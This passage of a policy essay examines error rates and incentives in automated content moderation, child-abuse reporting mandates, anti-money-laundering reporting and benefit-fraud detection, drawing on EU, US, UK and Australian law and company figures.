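The DSA still gives platforms reasons to remove posts. A platform that hosts users' content is generally not liable for illegal posts it doesn't know about, but it can lose that protection if it learns of one, for example from a notice, which anyone can send, and fails to act quickly. Very large platforms must also assess and reduce the risks their services create, including the spread of illegal content and harm to freedom of expression. They face fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover if they don't.

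When a platform removes a post, it must give the user reasons. All but small platforms must also let users complain for free for at least six months after a decision. Article 20 requires platforms to decide those complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". A person who reported a post can use the same procedure if the platform leaves it up, so appeals can correct failures to remove harmful posts as well as wrongful removals. A user who is still dissatisfied can go to an independent dispute body, but its decision does not bind the platform.

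The first decision to remove a post may therefore be fully automatic, with staff reviewing it only if somebody appeals. This takes much less staff time than checking every removal. YouTube removed 11.4 million videos worldwide between April and June 2020 and received about 325,000 appeals. If each review took the same time, checking every removal would have taken about 35 times as much staff time as deciding the appeals.

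The cheaper arrangement leaves mistakes in place when nobody appeals. People may decide not to appeal because they doubt it will work, they are embarrassed, or a post about yesterday's news is no longer worth restoring. The DSA also requires platforms to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools, which could reveal mistakes that users don't contest. Those indicators are useful only if the platform measures them on a representative sample instead of counting successful appeals.

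### How the EU Court upheld copyright filters

EU copyright law comes closer to requiring a search of every upload. Article 17 of the 2019 copyright directive makes services such as YouTube liable for unlicensed works that their users upload. To avoid liability, a service that can't get a licence must make "best efforts" to block works that rightsholders have identified to it. Poland asked the EU Court to annul the parts that require this blocking, arguing that services could comply only by filtering uploads before publication.

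In April 2022, in *Poland v Parliament and Council* (C-401/19), the EU Court of Justice found, largely as Poland had argued, that services with very large numbers of uploads had no practical alternative to automatic filters, and that filtering restricts freedom of expression. It still upheld Article 17 of the EU Copyright Directive because of its safeguards.

The most important safeguard is that a platform's cooperation with rightsholders must not block lawful uploads, including quotations and parodies. The Court read this as an obligation to achieve a specific result, whereas the duty to block infringing works requires only best efforts. It added that a filter that can't adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads would be incompatible with freedom of expression. Platforms need to act only on relevant information from rightsholders, and they don't have to block an upload if they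 would need to make an independent legal assessment to know it was unlawful. Users must have access to a complaint procedure with human review, an outside dispute body and the courts.

The copyright directive therefore reverses the emphasis in the Online Safety Act, with stronger wording on protecting lawful uploads than on detecting unlawful ones. The Court asked for filters that distinguish adequately between the two. It can't have meant that a filter must never make a mistake, since no real filter could meet that standard, but it gave no maximum false positive rate. This leaves some of the same uncertainty that Smith criticised in Ofcom's draft.

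Germany's law implementing the directive is more specific. It presumes that an upload is lawful if it uses less than half of a work, combines it with other content, and takes only a small amount, such as up to 15 seconds of film or music or 160 characters of text. The platform generally has to leave such an upload online while it handles any complaint from the rightsholder. A user who exceeds the small amount can mark the upload as lawful when the platform is about to block it. Fixed limits make outcomes easier to predict, but they are only a rough guide to legality because a short clip can contain the most valuable part of a broadcast, such as the only goal in a football match.

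The scale of YouTube's copyright system, Content ID, shows why appeals alone may not satisfy the Court's test. In the first half of 2021, the system made about 722 million claims worldwide. Users disputed about 0.5% of them and won 60% of those disputes, so roughly 2.2 million claims failed. Because most claims leave the video up and send its advertising revenue to the rightsholder, far fewer than 2.2 million lawful videos were blocked. But some users who didn't dispute a claim might have won.

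### YouTube's heavier automation in 2020

When the pandemic closed offices in March 2020, YouTube had far fewer people available to review videos. It could have removed only what its remaining staff could check. Instead it let its software remove more videos without prior human review, and it accepted lower accuracy on subjects such as child safety and violent extremism so that it would miss less. YouTube's transparency figures for the two quarters were:

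| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos restored after an appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 49% |
| Share of removals reversed on appeal | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Removals rose by 87%, and the number of videos restored after an appeal almost quadrupled. People appealed nearly the same share of removals in both quarters, 2.7% and then 2.9%, so a greater willingness to appeal does not explain most of the rise in restored videos. The most likely explanation is that YouTube wrongly removed more videos. The true increase may be larger than the table shows, because the new system began in mid-March and also affected the end of the first quarter.

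The figures don't show YouTube's actual false positive rate. If the only mistakes in the second quarter were the 161,000 that YouTube corrected, 1.4% of removals were mistakes. If videos whose owners didn't appeal were wrongly removed as often as those whose owners did, the share was about half. The true share is probably well below half, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal. YouTube also generally didn't penalize a channel when software removed a video without human review, so some owners had less reason to contest a mistake.

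It is also unclear how much more harmful material YouTube caught. Many of the extra 5.3 million removals must have been correct unless mistakes were extremely common, but the pandemic changed what people uploaded, and YouTube introduced new rules on medical misinformation. Nobody can calculate the change in recall without knowing how many harmful videos there were in each quarter.

YouTube brought back more human review in September 2020, and removals fell to about 7.9 million in the July to September quarter. The episode is now mainly of historical interest because classifiers have improved a great deal since then. A company that replaced reviewers with software today could reduce errors, as Meta reported in 2026 for some kinds of content.

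### Meta's narrower enforcement from 2025

In January 2025, Meta said that one or two of every ten removals it made might have been mistakes. It decided to limit proactive scanning to illegal and severe violations, such as terrorism, child exploitation, drugs and fraud, and to rely on user reports for less serious ones. It also raised the level of confidence its systems needed before removing a post.

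Meta reported that enforcement mistakes in the US fell by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Over the same period, two of its measures of harmful content on Facebook rose. These measures estimate how many views, out of all views of content, were of posts that broke a rule:

| Share of views on Facebook | October to December 2024 | January to March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
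| Bullying and harassment | 0.06–0.07% | 0.07–0.08% |
| Violent and graphic content | 0.06–0.07% | About 0.09% |

Meta attributed the rise in bullying to a burst of such posts in March. For violent content, it also named its own efforts to reduce mistakes as one cause. This is reasonably good evidence of a trade-off, because a company has little reason to blame a popular policy for an unwelcome result. Violent content rose by roughly two-fifths. The increases were tiny as shares of all views, but even a hundredth of a percentage point of Facebook's views is a huge number.

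By the third quarter of 2025, about one in ten removals from Facebook and Instagram was still a mistake. This is at the lower end of the range Meta gave in January, so the error rate seems to have fallen less than the number of mistakes, which is possible if Meta removes far fewer posts. If 15% of Meta's 7.4 million hateful-conduct removals in the first quarter of 2024 were wrong, and 10% of the 3.4 million a year later, wrongful removals would have fallen from about 1.1 million to 340,000, a drop of 69%. Correct removals would also have fallen, from 6.3 million to 3.1 million, which is about four fewer correct removals for each mistake avoided.

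Even that calculation would not show that 3.2 million posts harmed people who would otherwise have been protected, because Meta rewrote its hateful conduct rules at the same time as it changed enforcement. It began to allow some statements it had previously banned, including claims that gay or transgender people are mentally ill. A post that was correctly removed under the 2024 rules might be allowed in 2025. Leaving it up would then count neither as a missed violation nor as an increase in prohibited content, although it may hurt the person it insults just as much. To separate the effects of the two changes, Meta would have to apply the 2024 rules to a sample of posts from both years.

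Later figures are also harder to compare because Meta changed how its samples are labelled. In the third quarter of 2025, its estimates for nudity and for violent content rose on both Facebook and Instagram, and its estimate for bullying rose on Facebook. Meta attributed the increases largely to better training and procedures for the people who label the samples. If those reviewers now recognise violations they used to overlook, the estimates can rise while users see no more harmful content than before. The change could also hide a real increase, unless Meta has the retrained reviewers relabel some of the old samples.

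## What happened when platforms were pushed to report more child abuse?

US law requires platforms to report any child abuse they find, but not to look for it. After Congress widened the reporting duty in 2024, reports of some crimes more than doubled, and police complained that many were useless. Some reports concerned adults or harmless pictures. Others may well have concerned real abuse but lacked the details police needed to find the offender or the child.

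### From platform to police

Platforms send their reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a private nonprofit that runs a national tip line. NCMEC tries to work out where each offence happened and passes the report to the police there. In the US, the report often goes to one of 61 regional task forces on internet crimes against children.

NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports, nearly all of them from just over 300 companies. About 77% concerned users outside the US, and NCMEC traced 1.9 million to individual US states. If the task forces received all 1.9 million, each would get an average of about 85 a day.

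Section 2258A of the federal criminal code requires companies to report apparent child-abuse images they know about, but it does not require them to monitor their users. Coffren (2025), who runs NCMEC's Exploited Children Division, told the Senate that the law also doesn't require companies to remove what they have reported or to supply substantive information about it. Congress has a constitutional reason to avoid ordering searches, because courts might then treat the companies as agents of the police, who generally need a warrant.

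The *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act*, or REPORT Act, became law in May 2024. It extended the duty to report to cover child sex trafficking and enticement, which means persuading a child to take part in sexual acts. The maximum fine for a first knowing failure to report rose from $150,000 to $850,000 for services with at least 100 million monthly users, and to $600,000 for smaller ones. Repeat failures can bring fines of up to $1 million. Companies must also keep the reported material for a year, which gives police more time to request it.

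Reports of enticement rose by 158% in 2025, to 1.4 million, and reports of child sex trafficking rose by 323%. NCMEC believes that the trafficking figures now give a more realistic picture of the crime. More than 800 of the enticement reports concerned an offender who had travelled to meet a child. But companies may also have started reporting crimes they already knew about, or reporting more conversations that were not crimes. The Act encourages over-reporting because it fines companies only for failing to report. It also gives them a reason to scan less, since they would then have less to report.

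### Why it matters whether an employee opened the file

In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched four of a user's email attachments to pictures that Google staff had classified as child abuse. Google reported the attachments without anyone there opening them, and an investigator in San Diego then opened them without a warrant. The federal appeals court for California and eight other western states held that the investigator's search violated the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. Police may repeat a private company's search without a warrant, but nobody at Google had looked at these files, so the investigator's search went further than Google's.

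Other appeals courts have accepted a hash match as enough, so the rule varies by region. A company rarely knows which court will hear a case, but it can avoid the problem by having an employee view each file before reporting it.

The warrant requirement is a safeguard that stops an officer from opening a parent's family photograph merely because software flagged it, but it also slows investigations of real abuse. The Decoder's *Using AI to detect and report child abuse material on social media*, which relays an investigation by the Guardian, reported that a warrant can take days or weeks and that automated reports often lack the information police need to get one. Review by an employee can serve both mandates, because it removes wrong flags and lets police open the correct ones immediately. But no US statute requires this review, and the company has to pay for it and have its staff look at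 images of abuse.

### What investigators and NCMEC complained about

In 2026, investigators testified that Meta was sending them "junk" tips. The word could cover both harmless material and real abuse that police can't trace. NCMEC gave more detail in a 16 March letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, who had asked which companies reported badly. The committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) summarises NCMEC's complaints about eight companies, which together filed 81% of the reports in 2025. The table adds the error count that Amazon (2026) gave Grassley in April.

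| Company | Reports in 2025 | Wrong or irrelevant flags | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly 11 million | Violent content unrelated to child abuse; adults flagged as possible children | Police could not pursue many reports of enticement and trafficking |
| TikTok | Over 3.6 million | Routine reports of unrelated content | |
| Amazon AI Services | Over 1.1 million | 99.6% of flags | No location or suspect in any report |
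| Snapchat | Over 752,000 | | Too little substance in reports about chats |
| Discord | Nearly 490,000 | Adult content and gore | No location or account details in reports about chats |
| X.AI | Over 135,000 | | Too little about the user in over 90% of reports |
| Grindr | Over 111,000 | | Location in only 4% of reports, down from 35% in 2024 |
| Roblox | Over 65,000 | | Child victims not identified in reports about chats |

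An empty cell means only that the summary lists no main complaint of that kind. Police called over 80% of Snapchat's reports unusable, its worst figure, but that covers only reports on which they had sent feedback. They may be more likely to comment on a bad report than a good one, so the share across all its reports may be lower.

A company can reduce wrong flags by raising its threshold or having people check them, but to make a correct flag usable, it has to add details such as an account name, an internet address or more of the conversation. X.AI resubmitted all its past reports with fuller user information after its affiliate X Corp intervened, which could make the reports usable without any change to the detector. Neither remedy helps with abuse that a company fails to report. NCMEC thought Roblox sent very few reports of groups that coerce children into harming themselves, compared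 with the number the public sent.

### Amazon's 1.1 million reports

Amazon's reports had both problems. The company was scanning pictures and videos from the public web before training AI models on them, and its software flagged 1,098,047 as possible matches to known abuse material. Staff later confirmed that 4,376 of them (0.4%) were abuse material. The other 1,093,671 would not have been useful even with full information, and NCMEC could not act on the confirmed ones until Amazon supplied web addresses.

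This happened with hash matching, usually the most reliable kind of detection. Amazon said in its transparency report that it had scanned "billions" of items. Even if it scanned ten billion, its software wrongly flagged about one harmless item in 9,000, compared with an estimated one in 50 billion for PhotoDNA. Some hash-matching tools also accept near-copies, such as cropped or resized pictures, and the operator must decide how close a match has to be. Amazon told Engadget that it had deliberately chosen an "over-inclusive threshold" (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*).

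That threshold made sense for filtering training data, because Amazon lost little by discarding a million harmless items out of billions, but it made much less sense for reports to NCMEC. Amazon could have discarded everything its software flagged and reported only what a person had confirmed. At one minute per item and six hours a day, the review would have taken one person about 3,050 working days, or 14 people roughly a year.

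In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Riana Pfefferkorn relays NCMEC's explanation that Amazon's reports included neither the file nor its hash. NCMEC therefore could not check the matches and learned of the false positives only in January 2026. None of 380,000 reports that Amazon made in early 2025 concerned AI-generated material, but the press had treated them as evidence of a surge in AI-generated abuse images because Amazon had ticked a box marked "Generative AI".

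Amazon says it warned NCMEC in 2024 that these reports would not be actionable and sent them through a separate channel from its other reports. According to NCMEC, an Amazon representative also said the company had designed the system not to keep information about the content or the user. Keeping less data can protect privacy, but Amazon can report a public web address, which shows where an image is, without collecting anything private about its users. Amazon now includes these addresses, so there was little real conflict with privacy.

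### Meta's reply

Meta (2026) answered Grassley on 19 May, acknowledging several problems but disputing NCMEC's overall account. It blamed the violent content on a fault in how its software bundled files, and blamed a burst of duplicate reports in mid-2025 on expanded scanning of Instagram. It said it had fixed both problems.

The dispute over age was harder to settle. Meta uses a classifier to spot children who claim to be adults, and NCMEC complained of false positives. In its letter, Meta described a different problem. Its reports had not explained why it thought a user was a child, so police lacked the evidence they needed to get a court's permission to demand the user's records. Meta has since added an explanation, the user's profile text and at least 30 messages to reports based on conversations. It also labels cases in which the classifier is the only evidence of age. Better explanations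 made these flags easier to investigate, but neither side has published how often the classifier was wrong.

Meta also said that NCMEC's software caused part of the burden on police. In September 2025 the two organisations created a category for sexual messages to children without aggravating factors, which NCMEC was supposed to make available for information instead of sending directly to the task forces. Meta says it discovered in January 2026 that a coding error at NCMEC was still sending these reports to the task forces, and that fixing it cut the number of non-image reports reaching investigators by about 45%.

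If that figure is right, many reports reached the wrong people even when Meta had labelled them correctly. But Meta gave no counts to support the figure, and the error can't explain complaints from before September 2025, because the category did not yet exist. The fix changed only where the reports went. Meta accepts that its enticement reports surged from 2024, partly because of the REPORT Act, and that the surge made it harder for police to decide which to investigate first.

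NCMEC also criticised Meta for failing to escalate a child's suicidal thoughts on 11 occasions. Meta replied that NCMEC had asked it to concentrate on the most urgent cases. Both accounts could be true, because a higher threshold for urgent reports gives staff more time for each one but makes the company more likely to miss a child in danger.

### What NCMEC said had improved

By August 2026, NCMEC considered all eight companies' reporting significantly better, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). Amazon had people confirm matches from the public web before reporting them. TikTok and Discord sent less irrelevant material, and Snapchat included more of each conversation. Grindr had resubmitted about 7,000 reports with better location data and promised to do the same for about 54,000. Meta had changed its process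 to ensure that the conduct it reported met the legal threshold, which suggests that some earlier reports did not.

NCMEC credited Grassley's inquiry, which opened in April 2026, for the changes, but some came earlier. Meta introduced its age label in December 2025, and NCMEC had already seen better reports from Amazon, Grindr and X.AI in early 2026. The committee's summary includes no figure for the share of reports that police can now use and no estimate of how much abuse the companies might miss as they report less, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

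### The EU's temporary permission to scan

Since December 2020, the EU's ePrivacy Directive has protected the confidentiality of messages on services such as webmail and chat apps, so companies need an exemption to scan them for child abuse. The exemption permits but does not require detection in private messages, whereas Ofcom's measures recommend detection in public posts.

The first exemption, from 2021, expired on 3 April 2026 because the European Parliament and the EU governments could not agree to extend it. Parliament then voted on 9 July to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages from a new exemption, and the governments accepted this on 23 July. CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026) reported that the new exemption lasts until 3 April 2028 while negotiations continue on a permanent law. In late 2026, companies can therefore scan unencrypted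 messages again, but the exemption doesn't oblige them to.

The text in the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026) requires companies to use the least intrusive technology available, limit errors as far as possible and assess the privacy risks in advance. When they scan text, their tools may only look for patterns that suggest abuse, not work out what the messages mean. Users must have a way to complain. Companies must delete the data within 12 months and publish their error rates every year.

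A person must also confirm any suspected new abuse image or grooming before the company reports it. The regulation does not require this for known images, although in parts of the US police may need a warrant to open reported files of known images that nobody has viewed. By treating known images differently, the EU assumes that hash matching is reliable. Amazon's results show that its reliability depends on how loosely a company sets the matching, so the general duty to limit errors still matters for known images.

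The previous exemption also required companies to report errors. The European Commission published these figures for 2023 and 2024:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% | 0.54% | Hash matches that reviewers did not confirm |
| Meta | 0.32% | 0.12% | Actions on content that Meta later reversed |
| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Flagged cases, mainly grooming, on which moderators took no action |
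| LinkedIn | 0% | 0% | Successful appeals, out of none |
| Microsoft | None given | None given | Too little data to calculate a rate |

Google and Yubo, a social app, measured the share of flags that were wrong. Yubo's share was much higher than Google's. More than one in eight of its flags in 2024 led to no action, which supports the requirement for a person to confirm suspected grooming. Meta's figure depends on users appealing. In 2024 Meta acted on about 1.5 million items, received appeals about 76,900 of them and restored 1,800, or 2.3% of those appealed. If the items nobody appealed were wrong equally often, Meta made about 35,000 mistakes, though the true number is probably lower, as with YouTube's appeals in 2020.

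The regulation required companies to give a separate error rate for each technology, but none did. None used the Commission's standard form either, which they said had arrived too late in the reporting period. The figures also leave out abuse that the tools missed. A regulator therefore can't use them to tell whether Meta's detection is better than Yubo's, or whether either company reduced its errors by catching less abuse. The new exemption again requires an error rate for each technology, and the first reports are due six months after it takes effect.

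## What happens when banks and benefit agencies must catch more fraud?

US law fines platforms for failing to report child abuse but not for sending useless reports. Banks have worked under similar incentives since 1996, when the US introduced *suspicious activity reports*. Banks send these to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, when they suspect a customer of money laundering or another crime. Benefit agencies also look for fraud, but when they flag a claim they usually act on it themselves, by investigating it, stopping payments or demanding money back. A wrong flag can therefore leave a family without income, while a wrong report from a bank may only waste an investigator's time, unless the bank also closes the account.

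### How larger fines can lead to fewer prosecutions

The government can fine a bank for not reporting a transfer that turns out to be money laundering, but it doesn't fine banks for reporting honest customers. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, modelled what this does to the value of the reports. In the model, a report can't convey how suspicious the bank was, so investigators know only whether the bank reported a transfer. Events then follow in this order:

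1. The bank decides whether to pay for a check on the transfer. Without a check, it can't file a report.
2. The check marks the transfer as suspicious or not. It is usually right but never certain.
3. The bank decides whether to report, which costs staff time.
4. Investigators decide how hard to look at reported and unreported transfers.
5. If they prove money laundering that the bank did not report, the government fines the bank.

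In an invented example of how the formulas work, 100 of 1,000 transfers are money laundering and the bank's checks are right 90% of the time. The checks mark 180 transfers as suspicious, and 90 of them are money laundering. Only 10 of the other 820 are. Ideally, the bank would report the 180 and investigators would concentrate on them. Suppose investigators establish the truth about 82% of reported transfers and 2% of unreported ones.

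The bank must then decide whether to report one of the 820 transfers that look innocent. If it stays silent, its expected fine is:

(10 / 820) × 2% × fine

If each report costs the bank $100, staying silent is cheaper when the fine is below about $410,000. Above that, reporting everything is cheaper.

The fine can also be too small to make checking worthwhile. If each check costs $10, the bank spends an average of $28 per transfer, because it also reports 18% of transfers at $100 each. Its checks catch money laundering in 9% of transfers, each of which would otherwise carry a 2% chance of a fine. Checking therefore saves the bank money only if the fine exceeds about $15,600.

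| Fine for a missed report | What the bank does | Reports | Launderers prosecuted, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to zero | Checks nothing | 0 | 16 |
| $15,600 to $410,000 | Reports suspicious transfers | 180 | 74 |
| Above $410,000 | Reports everything | 1,000 | 16 |

Investigators establish the truth about 164 transfers in every row. When the bank files 180 reports, they spend most of their effort on transfers that have an even chance of being money laundering. When it files 1,000, they might as well choose transfers at random. Very high fines are worse than no fines, because prosecutions are equally rare and the bank has also paid for 1,000 checks and 1,000 reports.

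Takáts argues that the bank in this model is an honest informant, so a larger fine changes what it tells investigators without preventing any crime by the bank. The argument economists often make for severe penalties, that they deter crime at low cost, therefore doesn't apply. The model also implies that fines should fall as money laundering becomes more harmful, because investigators then examine unreported transfers more closely, which already makes it riskier for the bank not to report. If they uncovered 2.4% of unreported cases instead of 2%, the highest fine that avoids over-reporting would fall from $410,000 to about $342,000.

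Takáts expected technology to make over-reporting worse by making reports cheaper. If AI drafting cut the cost of a report from $100 to $10, the upper limit on effective fines would fall to $41,000, and banks facing a $100,000 fine that used to work would report every transfer. More accurate checks would raise the limit, to about $1.8 million if they were right 95% of the time and reports still cost $100. AI's effect on over-reporting therefore depends on whether it improves banks' judgement faster than it cuts the cost of filing.

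The paper proposes three remedies. The government could lower its fines, or temporarily exempt banks with good reporting records from them. It could also charge a fee for each report, because every extra report makes the others less useful. In the example, a $90 fee on a report that costs $10 to write would restore the $410,000 limit. The government could return the fees to the industry as a whole without weakening the incentive. A fee becomes essential if reports are very cheap to write. If each one cost $1, any fine large enough to make the bank check its transfers would also make it report them all.

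The model understates one drawback of a fee. Real suspicions vary in strength, and a small bank might not report a weak but correct one. The model also counts the harm from money laundering and what banks and investigators spend, but not the harm to innocent customers such as Bob Dole, the former US presidential candidate, whom a bank wrongly reported. Counting that harm would strengthen the case for a fee.

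### Do investigators use the reports?

Takáts compared the model with US data up to 2004. FinCEN's fines for missed reports rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Banks' annual filings grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Federal money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. These trends fit the model, but prosecutors' priorities also changed after the September 2001 attacks, and a report can help prove fraud or tax evasion without producing a money-laundering case.

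By contrast, *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks before and after inspections by the authorities. Inspections led banks to file more reports, and not only low-quality ones. This result is also compatible with the model if those banks had been reporting too little, because more pressure then produces useful reports. Whether a regulator should increase or reduce the pressure depends on whether its banks report too little or too much.

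Some American politicians think US banks report far too much. In a June letter to FinCEN, leaders of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) wrote that financial institutions filed about 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in 2025 and that 4% of these reports lead to follow-up inquiries from law enforcement. But the 4% comes from a 2018 report by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, and it probably understates how useful the reports are, because investigators can search them without contacting the bank. In September 2026, for example, FinCEN linked 33,904 reports to about $12.7 billion in suspected cryptocurrency investment scams, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). A report that prompted no inquiry could still have helped reveal that pattern.

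The committee's letter also mentions the 21.5 million reports that institutions filed in 2025 on cash transactions above $10,000. Congress's auditors found in 2024 that law enforcement had accessed only 5.4% of such reports. This is poor evidence that banks raise too many false alarms, because they must file these reports whether or not they suspect anything. The obvious cause here is the threshold, which has stayed at $10,000 for more than 50 years while prices have risen. The committee wants to raise it, along with the $5,000 threshold that typically applies to suspicious activity reports.

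A low rate of use alone does not show that fear of fines caused the excess reports. Researchers would need to know whether the share of useful reports falls when penalties rise, but the 4% figure covers only one point in time.

### The US proposal to judge banks by effectiveness

In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed new rules for the anti-money-laundering programmes of banks, casinos, brokers and other financial firms. It acknowledged that its existing rules "do not provide standards for program effectiveness". Under the proposal, a programme would count as effective if the firm had *established* and *maintained* it. To establish a programme, a firm would have to assess its own risks, design reasonable procedures for them, train staff, arrange independent tests and appoint a responsible officer. To maintain it, the firm would have to carry it out "in all material respects".

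Under this definition, a bank could have an effective programme without showing how much money laundering it catches. FinCEN accepts that no firm can detect and report every illicit transaction. Results would matter more when FinCEN decides whether to penalise a bank, because it would consider whether the bank had given law enforcement "highly useful information" and whether its innovations had "demonstrable outputs". The law firm Paul, Weiss takes this to mean that effective use of AI would be a mitigating factor.

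The proposal would also make penalties less likely. Once a bank had set up a proper programme, FinCEN could take enforcement action under the programme rule only for a "significant or systemic" failure to carry it out. Federal bank regulators that use FinCEN's authority would face the same limit on major supervisory action, and would generally have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice. In Takáts's model, a lower chance of a fine has the same effect as a smaller fine, so the proposal could reduce defensive reporting. It could also reduce useful reporting if banks respond by checking less.

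FinCEN encourages machine learning and generative AI but does not require any particular technology. It says that firms that experiment responsibly with new technology will face no extra risk of a penalty solely for using it. SIFMA (2026), which represents US securities firms, asked FinCEN to move this assurance from its explanatory text into the rule itself, where it would bind regulators. The House committee complained that some regulators had made banks run old and new systems side by side, which removes much of the financial reason to adopt AI. But running both for a while lets a bank see which suspicious customers the new system misses.

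Transparency International U.S. (2026), the American branch of the anti-corruption organisation, supports the aim but warns that banks could use AI to justify cutting staff or weakening human review. It adds that a bank can produce fewer alerts by improving its system to reduce false positives, but also by "turning down the sensitivity of its monitoring". It therefore wants the rule to state that a fall in reports or alerts does not by itself show that a programme is effective.

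Banks worry that regulators will hold them responsible for results they can't control. According to Compliance Alliance's *Something Happening Here…What It Is Ain’t Exactly Clear* (2026), a bank controls the quality of its monitoring, staffing and reporting, but not whether the police use a report well or whether prosecutors pursue the case. Two banks could send equally good reports about the same kind of scam and get different results because one local police force has more investigators. SIFMA asked for a rule that no programme be deemed ineffective solely because of its metrics, and ICBA (2026), which represents community banks, wanted FinCEN to say that an effective programme need not be perfect.

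A regulator can meet much of this objection by using tests that don't depend on what a prosecutor decides months later. It can check whether the bank's reports identify the people and accounts involved and explain the suspicion, all of which the bank controls. It can also sample transactions the bank did not report and count how many it should have reported.

The limit on penalties carries a different risk. Compliance Alliance observes that programmes usually fail gradually, through thin staffing and unresolved problems, so a regulator that must wait for a systemic failure may act too late. FinCEN would count a monitoring system that misses large volumes of transactions, or a bank that consistently ignores warnings, as possible grounds for action. Transparency International U.S. wants the rule to say that a failure in one high-risk business, such as private banking, can also be grounds for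 action. Otherwise a bank might escape action because its monitoring of ordinary accounts works well.

The rule was still a proposal in late October 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. Three other bank regulators published matching proposals in April, and the Federal Reserve followed in July. FinCEN plans to give firms 12 months to comply after it issues a final rule, but SIFMA asked for 24. Meanwhile, FinCEN has continued to fine firms. In August 2026 it fined UBS Financial Services $125 million, its largest penalty against a broker-dealer under these laws and its second against that firm.

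### Testing the models themselves

US bank regulators have a separate set of expectations for *model risk*, the danger that a bank's model is wrong or that staff misuse it. Guidance from 2011 told banks to document their models, have them tested by people who did not build them, and keep checking how they perform. It covered all kinds of models, including those that value loans or estimate losses. In 2021 the regulators issued a statement on how the guidance applied to anti-money-laundering systems, partly because banks feared that examiners would treat the guidance as binding rules.

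New guidance in 2026 replaced the 2011 document and withdrew the 2021 statement, but it leaves out generative AI. It therefore covers testing a conventional classifier that a bank uses to score payments, but not a language model that reads the resulting alerts, closes some and drafts reports on others. A mistake by either system can let a money launderer go undetected or bring suspicion on an honest customer.

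Leaving out generative AI avoids fixing detailed expectations for a technology that changes every few months, but it also leaves examiners without a common standard. A bank still can't assume that it may deploy a language model untested, because its anti-money-laundering programme must be reasonably designed. FinCEN thinks that traditional model-risk expectations may be "overly burdensome and ill-fitted" to illicit finance. One difference between credit models and laundering models is that a bank eventually learns which borrowers defaulted, but often never learns which customers were laundering money. It can measure a laundering model's precision by having investigators examine the alerts, but to estimate recall it also has to examine customers the model did not flag.

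### When the bank closes the account

A bank that has reported a customer several times may close the account. The customer might bring in a few hundred dollars a year, while a missed crime could cost the bank millions. For similar reasons, some banks have avoided whole groups of customers, such as money-transfer businesses. This practice, known as *de-risking*, protects the bank but can push people towards unregulated services, where investigators see less.

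Governments have responded with safeguard mandates. A US executive order of August 2025 opposes "politicized or unlawful debanking". FinCEN's proposal is meant to ensure that banks base account closures on genuine risks and the facts of the case. Transparency International U.S. objects that high-risk customers could use such language to pressure a bank into keeping them. It wants FinCEN to confirm that a bank may close an account if, for example, the customer refuses to explain where the money came from.

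Since April 2026, UK banks and payment firms have generally had to give 90 days' notice before closing a new payment account, up from two months, and explain the decision in enough detail for the customer to understand it. The exceptions, including one for suspected serious crime, cover many of the cases in which a fraud detector flags a customer, so the rule gives the least protection where wrong flags are likely to matter most.

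Bans on tipping off suspects also limit what a bank can explain to customers, but less than some banks had assumed. In September 2026 US regulators reminded banks that they must not reveal a suspicious activity report or anything that would disclose its existence, but may discuss the underlying facts. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may tell a customer that it closed or restricted an account because of suspected fraud, and may ask what a payment was for.

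The EU's anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, lets banks use AI but requires "meaningful human intervention" in any decision to refuse or end a customer relationship, refuse an occasional transaction, or change how closely the bank checks the customer. Customers can obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it. These rights do not extend to suspicion reports, and filing one is not among the listed decisions that require human intervention.

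The EU concentrates human review on the decisions that affect customers most directly. A bank could let software file reports while a person decides whether to close accounts. That would protect customers' access to their accounts, but it would also make reports cheaper to file, which in Takáts's model encourages banks to file too many.

### Two benefit scandals

The most damaging wrong flags have come from benefit agencies. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents for childcare-benefit fraud during the 2000s and 2010s. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to choose which claims staff should check, and lacking Dutch citizenship raised a claim's risk score. According to Amnesty International, the staff who checked these claims did not know why a claim had received a high score.

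The authority read the law as requiring parents to repay an entire year's benefit over a small error, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the childcare bill. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros. Parents could appeal, but the country's highest administrative court accepted this strict reading until 2019. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

Australia's Robodebt scheme caused similar harm without AI from 2015 to 2019. It took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then lost their job would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which they had correctly reported no income and received benefits. The government then demanded money back unless the person could prove otherwise, often with payslips from several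 years earlier.

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people through a scheme that a royal commission in 2023 called "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". When some of them appealed, tribunal members ruled as early as 2017 that averaged income did not prove a debt. The department did not challenge those rulings in court or apply them to everyone else, so the appeals corrected individual debts while the scheme continued.

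### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

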